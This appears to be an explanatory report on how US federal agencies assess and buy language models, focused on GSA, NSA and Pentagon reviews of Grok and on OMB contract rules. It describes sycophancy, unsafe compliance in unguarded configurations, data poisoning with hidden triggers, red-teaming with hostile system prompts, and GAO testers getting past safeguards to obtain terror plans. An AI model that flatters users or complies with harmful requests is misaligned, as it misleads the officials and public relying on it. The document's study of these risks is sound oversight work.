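# Assessing Large Language Models for US Federal Use: Safety, Alignment and Sycophancy

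## What is a federal suitability assessment of a language model?

A suitability assessment of a language model is a judgement about whether the model is fit for government work, based on tests of how it behaves. A language model is a program that produces text in response to text, and ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are products built around such models. US federal agencies used to consider such software one application at a time, but they now buy it for whole workforces to draft, summarise, write code and do whatever else employees ask of it. In September 2026, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, put the number of government employees with access at over one million, as Will reported in *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028* (2026). Its latest deal opens the product to about 23 million people across all levels of government.

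"General federal use" means that a model is available to ordinary staff, across agencies, for everyday tasks that nobody has specified in advance. This is harder to assess than a single application. A team that wants a model to sort help-desk tickets can run last year's tickets through it and count the mistakes, but nobody can collect beforehand the questions that a million employees will type into a chatbot. Assessors therefore have to test general tendencies, such as whether the model refuses requests it should refuse, and hope that these carry over to tasks nobody has tested.

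### From training to the product on the desk

Developers build a language model in two stages. In the first, pretraining, they train a neural network (a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers) to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in an enormous body of text. The training procedure compares each prediction with the actual next token, then adjusts the numbers slightly to make that token more probable. Over trillions of tokens, the network learns grammar, facts and programming languages. It also learns errors, propaganda and dangerous instructions in the text, since no one can read all of it first.

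A network at this point continues text fluently but does not reliably follow instructions. The developer therefore shows people two answers to the same request and asks them to mark the better one. It uses many such comparisons to train a separate scoring model, in which the gap between two answers' scores predicts which one people would pick. The developer then trains the language model further to produce high-scoring answers. Developers also use other material at this stage, including worked examples and problems with checkable solutions. This stage trains the model to be helpful and to refuse some requests. It also trains the model to give answers that please raters, which are not always true.

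The product that reaches a federal employee has further layers. Its operator, which may be the vendor or the agency, gives the model a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that come before anything the user writes. A system prompt might instruct the model to stick to procurement questions or to decline legal advice. Separate programs called filters can screen the user's requests and the model's answers. These layers can change behaviour considerably without changing the model itself, so a test result applies to a particular configuration. Testing the model without a protective system prompt or outside filters (an unguarded configuration) shows what its training alone will prevent, while testing the finished product shows the behaviour staff will encounter. A model can do badly on the first test and well on the second, so a buyer needs to know which test produced a reported score.

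### Four separate decisions

Three offices are central to how the government chooses language models. The General Services Administration (GSA) is the central purchasing agency, and says that more than $110 billion in goods and services is bought through its federal contracts. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the White House, issues binding instructions on how agencies buy and use AI. The third office, which tests models, is part of the standards agency NIST and was until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* gives its new name, which follows the administration's change of vocabulary from "AI" to "super intelligence". CAISSI works through voluntary agreements with developers and concentrates on national-security dangers such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons,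 which are far removed from whether a chatbot gives a contracting officer sound advice. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), the office is small, with $10 million a year and no permanent leader, and has stopped publishing its research.

Between a vendor's offer and an employee's screen lie four decisions that press releases and news stories often run together.

| Decision | Who makes it | What it settles |
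|---|---|---|
| Price agreement (OneGov) | GSA and the vendor | What agencies pay, and which of them may order |
| Security authorisation (FedRAMP) | The FedRAMP programme, in some cases with a sponsoring agency | Whether the cloud service protects government data well enough |
| Admission to a shared platform (USAi) | GSA | Whether agencies can try the model there |
| Approval of a use | The agency concerned | Whether this model may do this job in this system |

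Imagine a company with a new chatbot called Heron that it wants to sell to the government. It begins with a OneGov agreement, a government-wide price deal with GSA. Some of these deals are close to free. The current price list, GSA's *Buy SI*, offers xAI's Grok for 42 cents per agency until March 2027 and Google's Gemini for 47 cents until February 2027. OpenAI and Anthropic instead give discounts on usage, of 50 and 40 per cent. (The "SI" in the title comes from a September 2026 executive order that told agencies to drop the term "artificial intelligence", an order that Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found they were following unevenly.)

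Zach Whitman, GSA's chief AI officer, said in MeriTalk's *GSA weighs cost model for USAi platform in 2027* that agencies did not want to buy everyone a licence without knowing what they would get in return, and that the OneGov deals were meant to overcome this "inertia problem". He told Nextgov/FCW, in *OneGov deals helping expand agencies' AI adoption, GSA official says* (2026), that the agreements were options GSA would like agencies to consider, which is much weaker than an endorsement.

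If Heron goes on the list at 40 cents, every federal agency can order it. The listing gives the price, the eligible buyers and the place to order, but no test results. At that price, a budget office also has little reason to ask the hard questions it would ask about a ten-million-dollar licence.

Heron must next go through FedRAMP, the federal programme that authorises the security of cloud services. Reviewers examine matters such as encryption, access controls and how fast the company patches flaws. Heron can go on sale before the review is finished, because GSA tells buyers that a cloud provider must either hold an authorisation or be in the process of getting one. AI services can use a faster track, FedRAMP 20x, which GSA credited with making it easier for Perplexity to get its own OneGov deal.

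Even a sound authorisation may give no information about a model's conduct, because how well a service guards an agency's files has little bearing on what the model inside it does when someone gives it tools and a goal. In August 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models went live for government work through ChatGPT Enterprise, a FedRAMP-authorised service, weeks after one of them had taken part in an autonomous digital attack (Kelley, *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use*, 2026). The model inside a service also changes, and by 10 September OpenAI was promoting a successor, GPT-6 Astra, to public servants.

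The decision closest to a suitability assessment is whether to admit a model to USAi, GSA's platform for agencies to try out and compare models. USAi has a chat assistant, an interface that lets agencies' own software call the models, and a console for comparing models and tracking their use. GSA evaluates a model in three ways before adding it, as officials explained in FedScoop's *GSA to unveil USAi, a new tool for federal agencies* at the launch in August 2025. The evaluations cover safety, such as whether the model produces hate speech, how well the model answers questions, and red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave. Agency administrators can see GSA's evaluations and choose models by their own priorities, such as cost, speed or sensitivity to bias.

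GSA does test Heron's behaviour for USAi, but it shows the results to administrators and doesn't test for any particular agency's work. USAi is also only one of several ways to get a model, since an agency that likes one can buy it on the ordinary federal market. If Heron failed the safety evaluation and GSA kept it off USAi, the 40-cent offer would still be available. Something similar happened with Grok, which was missing from USAi at launch. GSA now sells it to every agency, although GSA's own reviewers raised safety objections.

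More than 25 agencies were using USAi by June 2026, and GSA planned to add 16 more by the end of the year, according to *GSA Plans to Expand AI Evaluation Platform to 16 More Federal Agencies* (Bordoloi, 2026). USAi was free for agencies until September 2026, when GSA introduced a "platform fee plus passthrough usage costs", as quoted in *USAi is no longer free for federal agencies, website update says* (Will, 2026). Agencies now pay for both the platform and their use of the models. As of 25 November, GSA's price list still did not give the amount of the platform fee.

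GSA is promoting USAi to agencies now that the platform is no longer free. FedScoop's *What do agencies get now that USAi isn't free?* (2026) reports that Ryan Palmer, who leads AI architecture at GSA, told agencies in October that the platform takes "most of the boring work" off their hands, meaning acquisition and testing. This can save a lot of time, since forty agencies don't each need to run the same generic tests. But a busy team may assume that all the testing is done. A generic test can show GSA whether Heron produces hate speech, but not whether Heron misreads the regulations of an agency it has never worked for.

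Each agency also has its own procedure for approving a particular use of AI. GSA's *AI strategies and compliance plan* (2025) describes the one for GSA staff. An oversight committee drawn from across the agency reviews every request to use AI, whether for a first look, a research project or full production. A production system needs a privacy assessment and an Authorization to Operate, in which a responsible official formally accepts the system's risks. High-impact uses also need an impact statement, an independent evaluation plan and results from real-world tests. Systems come up for renewal every year.

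If GSA's committee approved Heron for summarising public comments, the public would learn of it through GSA's inventory of AI uses. The inventory entry would record that the agency uses Heron and for what, but not how often Heron invents a comment or drops an inconvenient one. Heron could pass all four decisions without anyone publishing those error rates, and every agency has been able to buy it since the first decision.

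### The work at stake

How much this matters depends on what the model is used for. GSA sorts its own AI activity into three tiers. Tier 1 is the chatbot, which employees use to draft documents and code, summarise meeting notes and look up policy, and which new staff use to get oriented. In Tier 2, an agency's software calls a model directly, for example to draft procurement language or correct errors in large administrative datasets. Tier 2 also includes agents, which are models that use tools to take actions over many steps. In GSA's examples, they gather regulatory references, check inputs and prepare recommendations for contracting officers. Tier 3 is AI embedded in existing systems. It includes energy forecasting for buildings, help-desk ticket routing and the face-matching software that Login.gov, the government's sign-in service, uses to verify people's identities. GSA classes the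 face-matching software as high-impact and subjects it to extra testing and human review.

GSA calls Tier 1 low-risk, which seems right for most of its uses, because a clumsy summary of a meeting does little damage and the person who attended can correct it. But the tiers mainly reflect how deeply a model is built into a system, which does not always match how serious the consequences are. An employee can paste a vendor's bid into the Tier 1 chatbot and ask whether it meets the requirements. The answer may influence an award as much as a Tier 2 tool would, without the programmed checks that a Tier 2 tool can have. Tier 1 also includes pilots in which chatbots answer questions about federal programmes from members of the public, who are badly placed to notice a wrong answer. General federal use falls mostly in Tier 1, where the uses are least defined and assessing the model itself matters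 most.

### What the tests look for

Researchers use "alignment" to mean how closely a model's behavior matches what its developers, operators and users legitimately intend. Three kinds of failure deserve particular attention from a government buyer, and each stems from how developers make these models.

Harmful compliance means carrying out a request that the model should have refused. Pretraining leaves dangerous knowledge in the model, and later training only teaches it when to withhold that knowledge, which it can learn unevenly. Scale AI, a company that builds tests for models, worked with CAISSI on a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm, and tested about 30 leading models on it. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that models usually answered even when they recognised a question as potentially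 dual-use. Answering is often correct, since most people who ask about chemical synthesis have legitimate reasons. It is more troubling that refusals did not become more common as the risk rose and the benefit fell, contrary to the researchers' expectations. Few federal employees will ask about toxic compounds, but more might ask for help wording a message so that it escapes a records request, or for a script that collects colleagues' personal details.

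Sycophancy is telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or sound judgement. Training on human preferences encourages it whenever raters favour answers that agree with them. Suppose a contracting officer writes that a bid looks non-compliant and asks the model to confirm it. A sycophantic model confirms it, when the officer needs a fresh reading of the bid. Content filters are little help, because the answer contains nothing forbidden and may even be right. The fault shows only when someone gives the model the same bid with the opposite hint and gets the opposite verdict.

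Corrupted training data is the hardest of these for a buyer to examine. The corruption can be accidental, as when the training text leans heavily one way on some subject. It can also be deliberate. In data poisoning, someone plants manipulated material in the data to change the model's behaviour. The change may stay hidden until a particular phrase appears in a request, so a model could pass every ordinary test and still carry it. A purchasing agency gets access to the finished model but seldom sees the data. CAISI's remit includes looking for this sort of hidden behaviour in the systems of foreign adversaries, but the chatbots on GSA's price list all come from American companies.

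## What did federal reviewers find when they tested Grok?

The National Security Agency, the Pentagon and GSA each looked at Grok between 2024 and early 2026, and reviewers in all three objected to it. The most specific objection came from GSA, whose staff found that Grok tended to go along with unsafe requests when it ran without a protective system prompt or outside filters. None of the three has published its review, so the evidence comes from interviews with officials, a contract announcement and what unnamed people told reporters. These sources describe how GSA tested Grok but don't give its scores.

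### The July 2025 outputs

Grok's maker, xAI, was founded by Elon Musk, who advised President Trump before the two fell out. xAI offers Grok as a chatbot and also runs an account on X, Musk's social network, where Grok replies to users publicly. In early summer 2025 the company seemed close to a federal deal. GSA employees met xAI's representatives on 4 June, and a service agreement on a reseller's website was marked "GSA Approved 6.26.25", according to FedScoop's *Grok for Government appears stalled for now*.

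In early July Grok began posting antisemitic and pro-Hitler comments on X. It called itself "MechaHitler" and produced conspiracy theories about people with Jewish surnames. xAI had apparently just added a line to Grok's system prompt telling it to "not shy away" from certain claims, and later removed it. The company apologised and blamed an update to a "code path". Both explanations may describe the same fault, since ordinary code assembles the instructions a model receives. Musk gave another explanation, saying Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", according to Notice & Comment, the blog of the Yale Journal on Regulation. By that explanation, users who wanted outrageous answers got them because the model complied too readily.

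If the added line was the main cause, a few words were enough to make Grok praise Hitler while GSA was preparing to buy it. An agency that tested Grok in June would have had results for a configuration that no longer existed in July. Any buyer of a vendor-hosted chatbot faces this problem, because the vendor can rewrite the system prompt overnight without telling anyone.

The deal fell through. Two people who knew of the discussions told Wired they believed the July posts were the reason. When GSA launched USAi in August, Grok was not on it, and the reseller, Carahsoft, no longer listed xAI among its federal offerings. GSA was still testing Grok, and a spokesperson told FedScoop that a model's absence "should not be interpreted as exclusion or a final determination".

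### Three system prompts

Zach Whitman of GSA described the tests that month in FedScoop's *Government coders are studying whether major AI models*. Grok 3 had become available on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, so GSA could study it without putting it to use. Whitman's staff planned to run each model first with no system prompt, "to see how it behaves in a neutral fashion", then with a system prompt, and finally with "a negative system prompt". He gave no example of a negative prompt, but the term suggests instructions that push the model towards misconduct.

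If a tester asks for a staff newsletter item that blames an ethnic group for a rise in crime, the model should refuse. The tester learns little from one refusal but can see where the protection comes from by comparing the three runs.

| No system prompt | Ordinary prompt | Hostile prompt | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses | Refuses | Refuses | Training alone prevents the answer, even under pressure |
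| Refuses | Refuses | Complies | The model is safe until someone changes its instructions |
| Complies | Refuses | Complies | The ordinary prompt supplies the protection |
| Complies | Complies | Complies | Ordinary instructions do not help |

The design suits Grok's history because, in the July incident, the vendor accidentally ran what amounted to a public hostile-prompt test on its own product. A buyer who tests only the finished chatbot cannot tell the first three rows apart, because the model refuses under the ordinary prompt in all three.

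Whitman said GSA approves models in "families", so the testers would evaluate Grok 3 and Grok 4 together and then take the results to a safety board, which would decide whether the behaviour met its standards. Whitman did not specify a pass mark, repeatedly stressed that the work was "a measurement perspective", and declined to speculate about putting Grok into use. Judging by a GSA employee's public code repository, the agency also seemed to be developing a red-teaming program called ViolentUTF, whose guide covers harms such as toxic language and misinformation. GSA would not tell FedScoop whether its own tests covered misinformation.

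### The September clearance

The White House wanted Grok back on sale while the safety staff were testing it. WIRED obtained an internal email in which GSA's leadership told staff to restore Grok as soon as possible to the Multiple Award Schedule, GSA's catalogue of pre-negotiated contracts. *White House Pushes GSA to Restore Grok for Federal Use*, Particle's summary of that reporting, adds that Grok 3 and Grok 4 then appeared in GSA's online store. WIRED also reported that internal reviews came before the listing. The email shows that the reviewers were not working in a neutral setting, but it concerned the listing and is not evidence that anyone altered a test result.

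GSA announced the 42-cent OneGov agreement in September 2025. It covered Grok 4 and a cheaper variant, Grok 4 Fast, and its 18-month term was the longest of any OneGov AI deal up to then. xAI promised to provide engineers to help agencies install the models.

An unnamed GSA official described the safety review in FedScoop's *xAI strikes GSA deal for Grok after weeks of speculation*. The AI safety team and data scientists from the chief data officer's office had analysed Grok 3 and Grok 4. They tried to reproduce the July outputs, tested for systematic bias and looked for the root cause. The chief data officer's office then determined that agencies could use Grok 4 within the safety team's guidelines. FedScoop went further in its summary line, writing that the safety team found that Grok 4 "met its guidelines".

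The two findings differ because a model that meets a safety guideline has passed, whereas a model that agencies can use within guidelines may need restrictions to be safe. The official's version is closer to a first-hand account, but makes the weaker claim. It also omits whether the team reproduced the July outputs and what it found the root cause to be.

Even by the official's account, the review had gaps. The deal included Grok 4 Fast, but the official mentioned tests only of Grok 3 and Grok 4. Approval by model family may explain this, but a faster, cheaper variant can behave differently from the model it resembles. Agencies may also have accessed the models differently from GSA's testers. Whitman had said that GSA used commercial models through the big cloud companies, inside GSA's own infrastructure. In September, GSA announced access to xAI's models with an "upgrade path" to FedRAMP-aligned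 subscriptions, which implies that the basic offer was not FedRAMP-aligned. An agency that bought the 42-cent product may therefore have received a different configuration from the one GSA's staff tested.

It is also unclear how independent the safety team was. GSA's *Artificial intelligence compliance plan* describes an AI Safety Team drawn from about ten offices, including those for legal advice, finance and human resources. One of the ten or so is the Federal Acquisition Service, whose commissioner, Josh Gruenbaum, promoted the xAI deal. Purchasing staff have knowledge of contracts that a safety team needs, but they also have a strong interest in the outcome of its review.

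Even after the agreement, GSA left Grok off USAi because internal safety testing was still going on, according to Briefly's *Trump administration has yet to implement Elon Musk's Grok*, a summary of a news exclusive. GSA was therefore selling Grok to every agency for real work while keeping it off the platform built for trying models out, although the sale surely called for the stricter test, if either did.

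### The internal report

The Wall Street Journal made the later findings public on 27 February 2026 in *Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot*. A GSA team that studied AI had written a report on Grok's safety problems and circulated it to the agency's top officials. The reviewers wrote that the failures "reflect a broader tendency toward unsafe compliance in unguarded configurations" and were not confined to edge cases.

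In that phrase, "unsafe compliance" means harmful compliance, and "unguarded configurations" most naturally refers to the first of Whitman's three conditions. By ruling out edge cases, the reviewers meant that the failures did not depend on rare or ingenious prompts. Without the report's prompts, failure rates and comparison models, nobody outside GSA can tell whether a "broader tendency" means one unsafe answer in five or one in fifty.

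Unsafe compliance is a different fault from sycophancy, though the two are easy to confuse. Public Citizen, an advocacy group that has campaigned to keep Grok out of government, conflated them on the day the Journal's article appeared. Its *Federal Officials Are Right to Warn About Grok Safety* said that GSA officials had found the model "overly compliant, susceptible to manipulation" and potentially out of line with government ethics standards. "Overly compliant" could mean that Grok helps someone write malicious code, which is harmful compliance, or that it tells a contracting officer her doubtful reading of a bid is right, which is sycophancy. Training that rewards a model for pleasing people can encourage both, and Musk's remark about July is consistent with either. But a refusal test does not measure flattery, so the finding on unsafe compliance does not show how sycophantic Grok is.

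The Journal also reported that, according to unnamed people who had reviewed Grok for the government, recent testing showed it was more susceptible than other models to "data poisoning". The claim is hard to interpret, because a tester who has only the finished model cannot easily tamper with the data xAI trained it on.

In the weeks before the Journal published its account, GSA officials were told to put xAI's logo on USAi, according to people familiar with the matter. The logo went up, but the platform offered only models from Anthropic, Google and Meta. Grok was still missing, largely because of safety concerns.

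Responding for GSA, Gruenbaum told the Journal that the agency evaluates frontier models rigorously, that "in this instance, we followed established procedures", and that it would "keep it on schedule". The last phrase probably refers to the Multiple Award Schedule, in which case GSA would keep selling Grok. Gruenbaum did not dispute the quoted finding. Musk and xAI did not respond to the Journal's requests for comment.

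The evidence from GSA is therefore of mixed quality. The Journal quoted the wording on unsafe compliance from a document, and the agency did not dispute it. The accounts of who circulated the report, why Grok stayed off USAi and who ordered the logo all come from unnamed people, so outsiders cannot check them, though they may well be right.

### Whether the two findings conflict

GSA's two statements about Grok could be consistent, even though it appeared to clear the model in September 2025 and condemn it a few months later. The third row of the table describes a model that complies when it has no system prompt and refuses when it has an ordinary one. From the same test results, one reviewer could truthfully report that agencies can use this model within guidelines, provided that the guidelines require a protective prompt, and another could report a tendency towards unsafe compliance in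 unguarded configurations.

The reviewers may also have tested for different things. The 2025 team was looking into one scandal, so it tried to reproduce antisemitic outputs and checked for bias. A model can pass such a check and still help with fraud or malicious code. xAI may also have changed the product between the two reviews. Any of these explanations would remove the contradiction, but the public evidence doesn't settle which is right.

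None of them helps GSA much, though. If Grok is safe only with protection around it, somebody has to supply that protection. GSA's announcement of the deal covered the price, engineers, training and upgrade path, but didn't mention a required system prompt or filter. An agency that uses xAI's own chat product relies on xAI's instructions, which can go badly wrong, as they did in July 2025. An agency whose software calls the model directly has to write its own instructions, and a hurried team may write two lines or none. GSA could most easily have added its own protections on USAi, the platform it runs, but Grok was not available there.

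Both findings about Grok can therefore be correct, even though they support opposite decisions about general federal use. "Usable within guidelines" is a reasonable basis for approving a single application whose owner has read the guidelines, but a poor one for opening a model to every agency, because the seller cannot know which configuration each buyer will run.

A defender of GSA could fairly reply that every model does worse without its protections, and answering that requires comparative figures. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reported that researchers at the Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog, covertly tested the four models in spring 2026 and got past the safeguards of all of them. The published results do not show which model did what. GSA could do much to settle the matter by releasing Grok's failure rates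 in each of the three conditions alongside those of the models it admitted to USAi.

### The NSA and the Pentagon

Defence agencies had doubts about Grok before GSA did. Unnamed people told The Wall Street Journal that the National Security Agency carried out a classified review of several language models in November 2024. The review reportedly found security concerns with Grok that other models, including Anthropic's Claude, did not have, and this deterred some parts of the Pentagon from using it. The Journal's sources did not say what the concerns were. The review predates Grok 3 and Grok 4, so it is weak evidence about the models now on sale.

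During the Biden administration, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office declined to pursue any use of Grok. According to the Journal's sources, this was because Grok's training data was difficult to trace, the model did not follow federal standards for responsible AI, and its guardrails were weak. They also said that xAI had not done enough red-teaming. Most of these complaints are about the developer's practices, which a buyer can judge only if the developer opens its records. Testing the model's answers would have revealed the weak guardrails but perhaps none of the other problems.

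The Pentagon's position changed under the Trump administration. In July 2025, the month of Grok's antisemitic posts, the Pentagon's AI office awarded xAI, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic contracts worth up to $200 million each. The team of Matthew Johnson, the department's chief of responsible AI, circulated internal memos in which it described Grok's safety problems and questioned whether the model was aligned with government ethics and standards. Johnson left in February 2026. People familiar with the matter told the Journal that he left partly because safety had become an afterthought. When the Journal asked Johnson, he pointed to a post in which he praised his team for delivering in "impossible situations". The post is suggestive, but it does not confirm the sources' account.

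By late February the Pentagon had agreed to use Grok in classified systems. The timing had a lot to do with a dispute over contract terms. Anthropic, whose Claude the military had relied on more, refused to let the armed forces use its models in every lawful scenario, while xAI agreed to. xAI's acceptance of those terms did not show that Grok behaved well in tests. Gregory Allen, a former Pentagon AI official now at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, told the Journal that he did not believe Grok and its rivals were "peers in performance" across the capabilities that matter to the department.

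Defence officials did find Grok effective at imitating an adversary, which is useful in war games, according to people familiar with the discussions. This is consistent with the GSA finding, since a model that readily takes on a hostile role may also readily carry out a hostile request. Whether that is a strength depends on who is using the model and for what. A Pentagon spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department was "excited" to have xAI on board and looked forward to putting Grok on GenAI.mil, its AI platform, very soon.

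Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), a Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the matter on 15 March, sending ten questions and requests with a deadline of 30 March. She requested the agreement with xAI and the department's communications with Musk and the company. She asked what would stop Grok from leaking classified information, what would protect it against data poisoning, and whether the department planned to use it in critical operational systems, where it might contribute to wrong targeting decisions.

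Warren asks for the missing evidence in two of her questions. In the sixth, she asks Hegseth to summarise each concern in the GSA and NSA analyses and explain what the department has done about it. In the tenth, she asks whether the department ran any test and evaluation process on Grok, as it does for other acquisitions. Full answers to both would show whether anyone had tested Grok in the configuration that the military meant to use. Warren took her account of the reviews from the Journal, so her letter adds no new findings and should not count as a second source on the reviews.

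### Grok in government since the reviews

Few agencies seem to have seriously taken up the 42-cent offer. AIChief's *feds slam groks poor quality* reports that Reuters reviewed federal records of AI use and found more than 400 entries that named a vendor. Grok or xAI appeared in three of them, or under one per cent. This suggests that formal adoption is low, but some use may be missing from the count because agencies did not always name a vendor and the records would not capture an employee's brief use of a chatbot.

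The Department of Energy's use of Grok illustrates the risk of buying a model before checking it. Branch (2026), in *The Trump Administration's Grok Dilemma*, reported that the department was piloting Grok at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which works on the safety of nuclear weapons. Staff there used it to answer questions, summarise material and draft documents. The department's inventory listed both the testing due before deployment and the impact assessment as "in-progress", which suggests that people were using the model before anyone had finished checking it for that setting. Branch works for Public Citizen and argues against any federal use of Grok, but the inventory entry is the department's own statement. The entry does not prove that the pilot caused harm.

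Grok has since reached the public through America.gov, a government chatbot that the administration launched on 29 September 2026 to answer questions using nearly 29,000 official sites. Joe Gebbia, the administration's chief design officer, told CNBC that the chatbot runs on Grok and Google's Gemini, and Blanco (2026) reported the same in *America.gov*. (SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, has acquired xAI, which now goes by SpaceXAI.) The chatbot contradicted President Trump on its first day and then began to avoid political questions, according to Stan (2026) in *America.gov AI chatbot contradicted Trump, then dodged politics*. A user who gets a bad answer has no obvious way to tell which model wrote it.

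GSA will have to decide whether to renew the 42-cent offer when it expires in March 2027.

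## What do federal rules require, and who does the testing?

If GSA renews the Grok offer in March 2027, it will face more contract rules than when it made the deal in September 2025. Since then, OMB has told agencies to require truthfulness and political neutrality in their contracts for language models, and GSA has issued its own AI clause. The rules on testing are weaker. OMB requires testing for uses of AI that could seriously affect people's rights or safety. For an ordinary office chatbot, agencies mostly collect documents from the vendor, and GSA's clause allows the government to run its own tests but doesn't require it to.

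### Rules that depend on the use

*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Executive Office of the President, 2025), better known as M-25-21, sets out OMB's general rules on using AI. The rules date from April 2025 and apply across the executive branch, except in national security systems. The strict requirements are for "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects someone's rights, privacy, health or safety, or their access to services such as housing, credit, jobs and government services. Decisions about critical infrastructure and sensitive government assets count too.

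OMB also lists 15 kinds of use that agencies must presume to be high-impact. They include medical diagnosis, deciding who gets benefits, identifying criminal suspects, and hiring, promoting or disciplining federal employees. An official who thinks the presumption is wrong in a particular case must notify the agency's chief AI officer in writing. A use can still be high-impact even if a person checks the output.

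Suppose an agency wants Heron, the imaginary chatbot, to screen job applicants. Before using it, the agency must test it under realistic conditions and write an impact assessment covering its purpose, data, costs and likely effects on privacy and civil rights. A reviewer inside the agency who had no part in developing the system must look for gaps, and a named official must sign to accept the risk. Once Heron is in use, the agency must monitor it, watch for later changes to it and train the staff who operate it. Where appropriate, rejected applicants must get a timely human review and a chance to appeal. If the agency doesn't meet these requirements, it must stop using Heron to screen applicants. Agencies had until April 2026 to document that their high-impact uses complied.

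Few agencies can inspect the inner workings of a commercial model, so OMB accepts two alternatives. Staff can put questions to the service and study the answers, or they can send test material to the vendor and get the results back. The second option is convenient, but a vendor that has seen the questions can train its next model on them, so the agency needs new questions each time. OMB's procurement guidance encourages agencies to check whether a vendor has trained on test questions.

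Agencies can avoid the requirements through waivers or pilots. A chief AI officer can waive a requirement if meeting it would increase risks overall or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The officer must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days, recertify it every year and publish a summary of the reasons. A pilot needs only the officer's certification to go ahead, and the agency then applies the usual requirements "where practicable". Pilots must be limited in scale and duration, but OMB gives no figure for either. The pilot exemption may explain how staff at Lawrence Livermore were using Grok while it was still being tested.

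Most general federal use falls outside these rules. For example, M-25-21 does not require an agency to test a chatbot before deploying it to summarise meetings, because nobody's rights depend on the summaries. For generative AI in general, OMB asks agencies to write an acceptable-use policy and set up adequate safeguards and oversight.

That seems enough while employees use the chatbot only for summaries. But a manager with 80 job applications to read can paste them into it and ask for the best ten. If the manager relies on the list, a low-risk tool has become the principal basis for a hiring decision. The agency should have tested the chatbot for that use, but only the manager knows about it. Rules based on use work well for a system built to do one job, because its owner knows the job in advance. An agency that offers a general chatbot may learn what employees use it for only afterwards,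 if at all.

### Rules that depend on the purchase

OMB issued a companion memo on acquisition, M-25-22, on the same day as M-25-21. Its topics include the preference for American AI and changes to a product after an agency has bought it. OMB Director Vought (2025) cited M-25-22 in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* when he told agencies to consider requiring updated disclosures from vendors that add new features or components to a model under contract.

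That would help with a new version of a model, but perhaps not with the kind of change that apparently caused Grok's July 2025 posts. A vendor could argue that one added line in a system prompt is neither a feature nor a component. Agencies also only have to "consider" the requirement, so some contracts may not include it.

M-25-21 has its own advice on buying AI, which is good but little noticed. OMB encourages agencies, "where practicable", to record where a model's training data came from, to keep testing the model in real-world conditions and to monitor it after the award, but does not require these steps. This advice would have suited the Grok purchase, since the Pentagon's AI office had reportedly found Grok's training data hard to trace.

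The newer purchasing rules come from Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which President Trump signed on 23 July 2025. The order sets two Unbiased AI Principles. The first, "truth-seeking", requires a model to answer truthfully when a user wants facts or analysis, prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, "ideological neutrality", requires a model to be a nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas". Developers must not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's outputs unless the user prompts those judgements or can readily see them.

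In December 2025, Vought's memo, M-26-04, turned the executive order into instructions for agencies. Any new solicitation or order for a language model must include contract terms on both principles, however the agency plans to use the model. An agency that orders Grok today must include these terms, even though GSA negotiated the price before the memo. Agencies should add the terms to older contracts where practicable, and at the latest before they use an option to extend the contract. Agencies also had until 11 March 2026 to give their staff a way to report answers that break the principles.

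### What vendors have to disclose

Agencies must get enough information from the vendor to decide whether a model complies. At a minimum, they must request four things:

- an acceptable use policy, which sets out what customers may and may not do with the product;
- a model, system or data card, which summarises matters such as training, known risks and test scores;
- resources for users, such as tutorials and developer guides;
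- a way for users to report answers that violate the principles, for which an email inbox is enough.

A large vendor can meet most of these requirements with material already on its website. Only the card is likely to include test results, and the developer chooses which ones.

An agency can ask for more if its planned use calls for it. Vought suggests asking about the system prompt, the kinds of output that filters block, the vendor's red-teaming for bias, and any training done abroad. The agency can also request the vendor's bias evaluations and the method behind them, such as pairs of matching prompts on political topics, along with scores on honesty and accuracy and a list of any controls that a reseller has added to another company's model. Vought notes that public-facing models may need this extra documentation. America.gov, which runs partly on Grok, seems to be a clear example.

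These optional disclosures could have helped with Grok. A buyer who saw the system prompt and filters could see how much protection they added and ask how the model would behave without them. But Vought tells agencies to limit additional requests to matters "directly relevant to the Principles". A model can be truthful and politically neutral and still write malicious code for anyone who asks, so the memo doesn't clearly cover harmful compliance, the failure that worried GSA's reviewers most.

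M-26-04 does not mention sycophancy either, although truth-seeking arguably covers part of it. If a contracting officer hints that a sound bid looks non-compliant and the model agrees, the model has given an untruthful analysis. The neutrality principle helps less because it makes an exception for judgements the user prompts. This exception is reasonable when a speechwriter asks for the best case for one side of a debate, but it also permits political sycophancy, where a model gives conservative answers to conservatives and liberal answers to liberals.

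The memo also leaves out data poisoning. The vendor may have to reveal which countries it trained the model in, but the memo does not suggest asking where the training data came from or how the vendor checked it for tampering. A data card might contain some of this information, but Vought says it is uncommon for a vendor to produce all three types of card, so an agency may get only a model card.

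An agency can address these omissions itself. Vought allows agencies to use the disclosures more broadly when comparing offers if the solicitation includes the relevant evaluation factors. A solicitation could therefore give credit for low sycophancy scores, but the agency would need someone who knew to ask for the scores and could judge them.

Agencies should make the memo's requirements "material to eligibility and payment", so that they can terminate a contract for default if the vendor refuses to correct a violation. Termination for default means that the vendor failed to perform, which is far worse for a company than losing a customer whose needs have changed. Because the penalty depends on a refusal, a vendor whose chatbot praised Hitler could probably avoid it by apologising and fixing the problem the next day.

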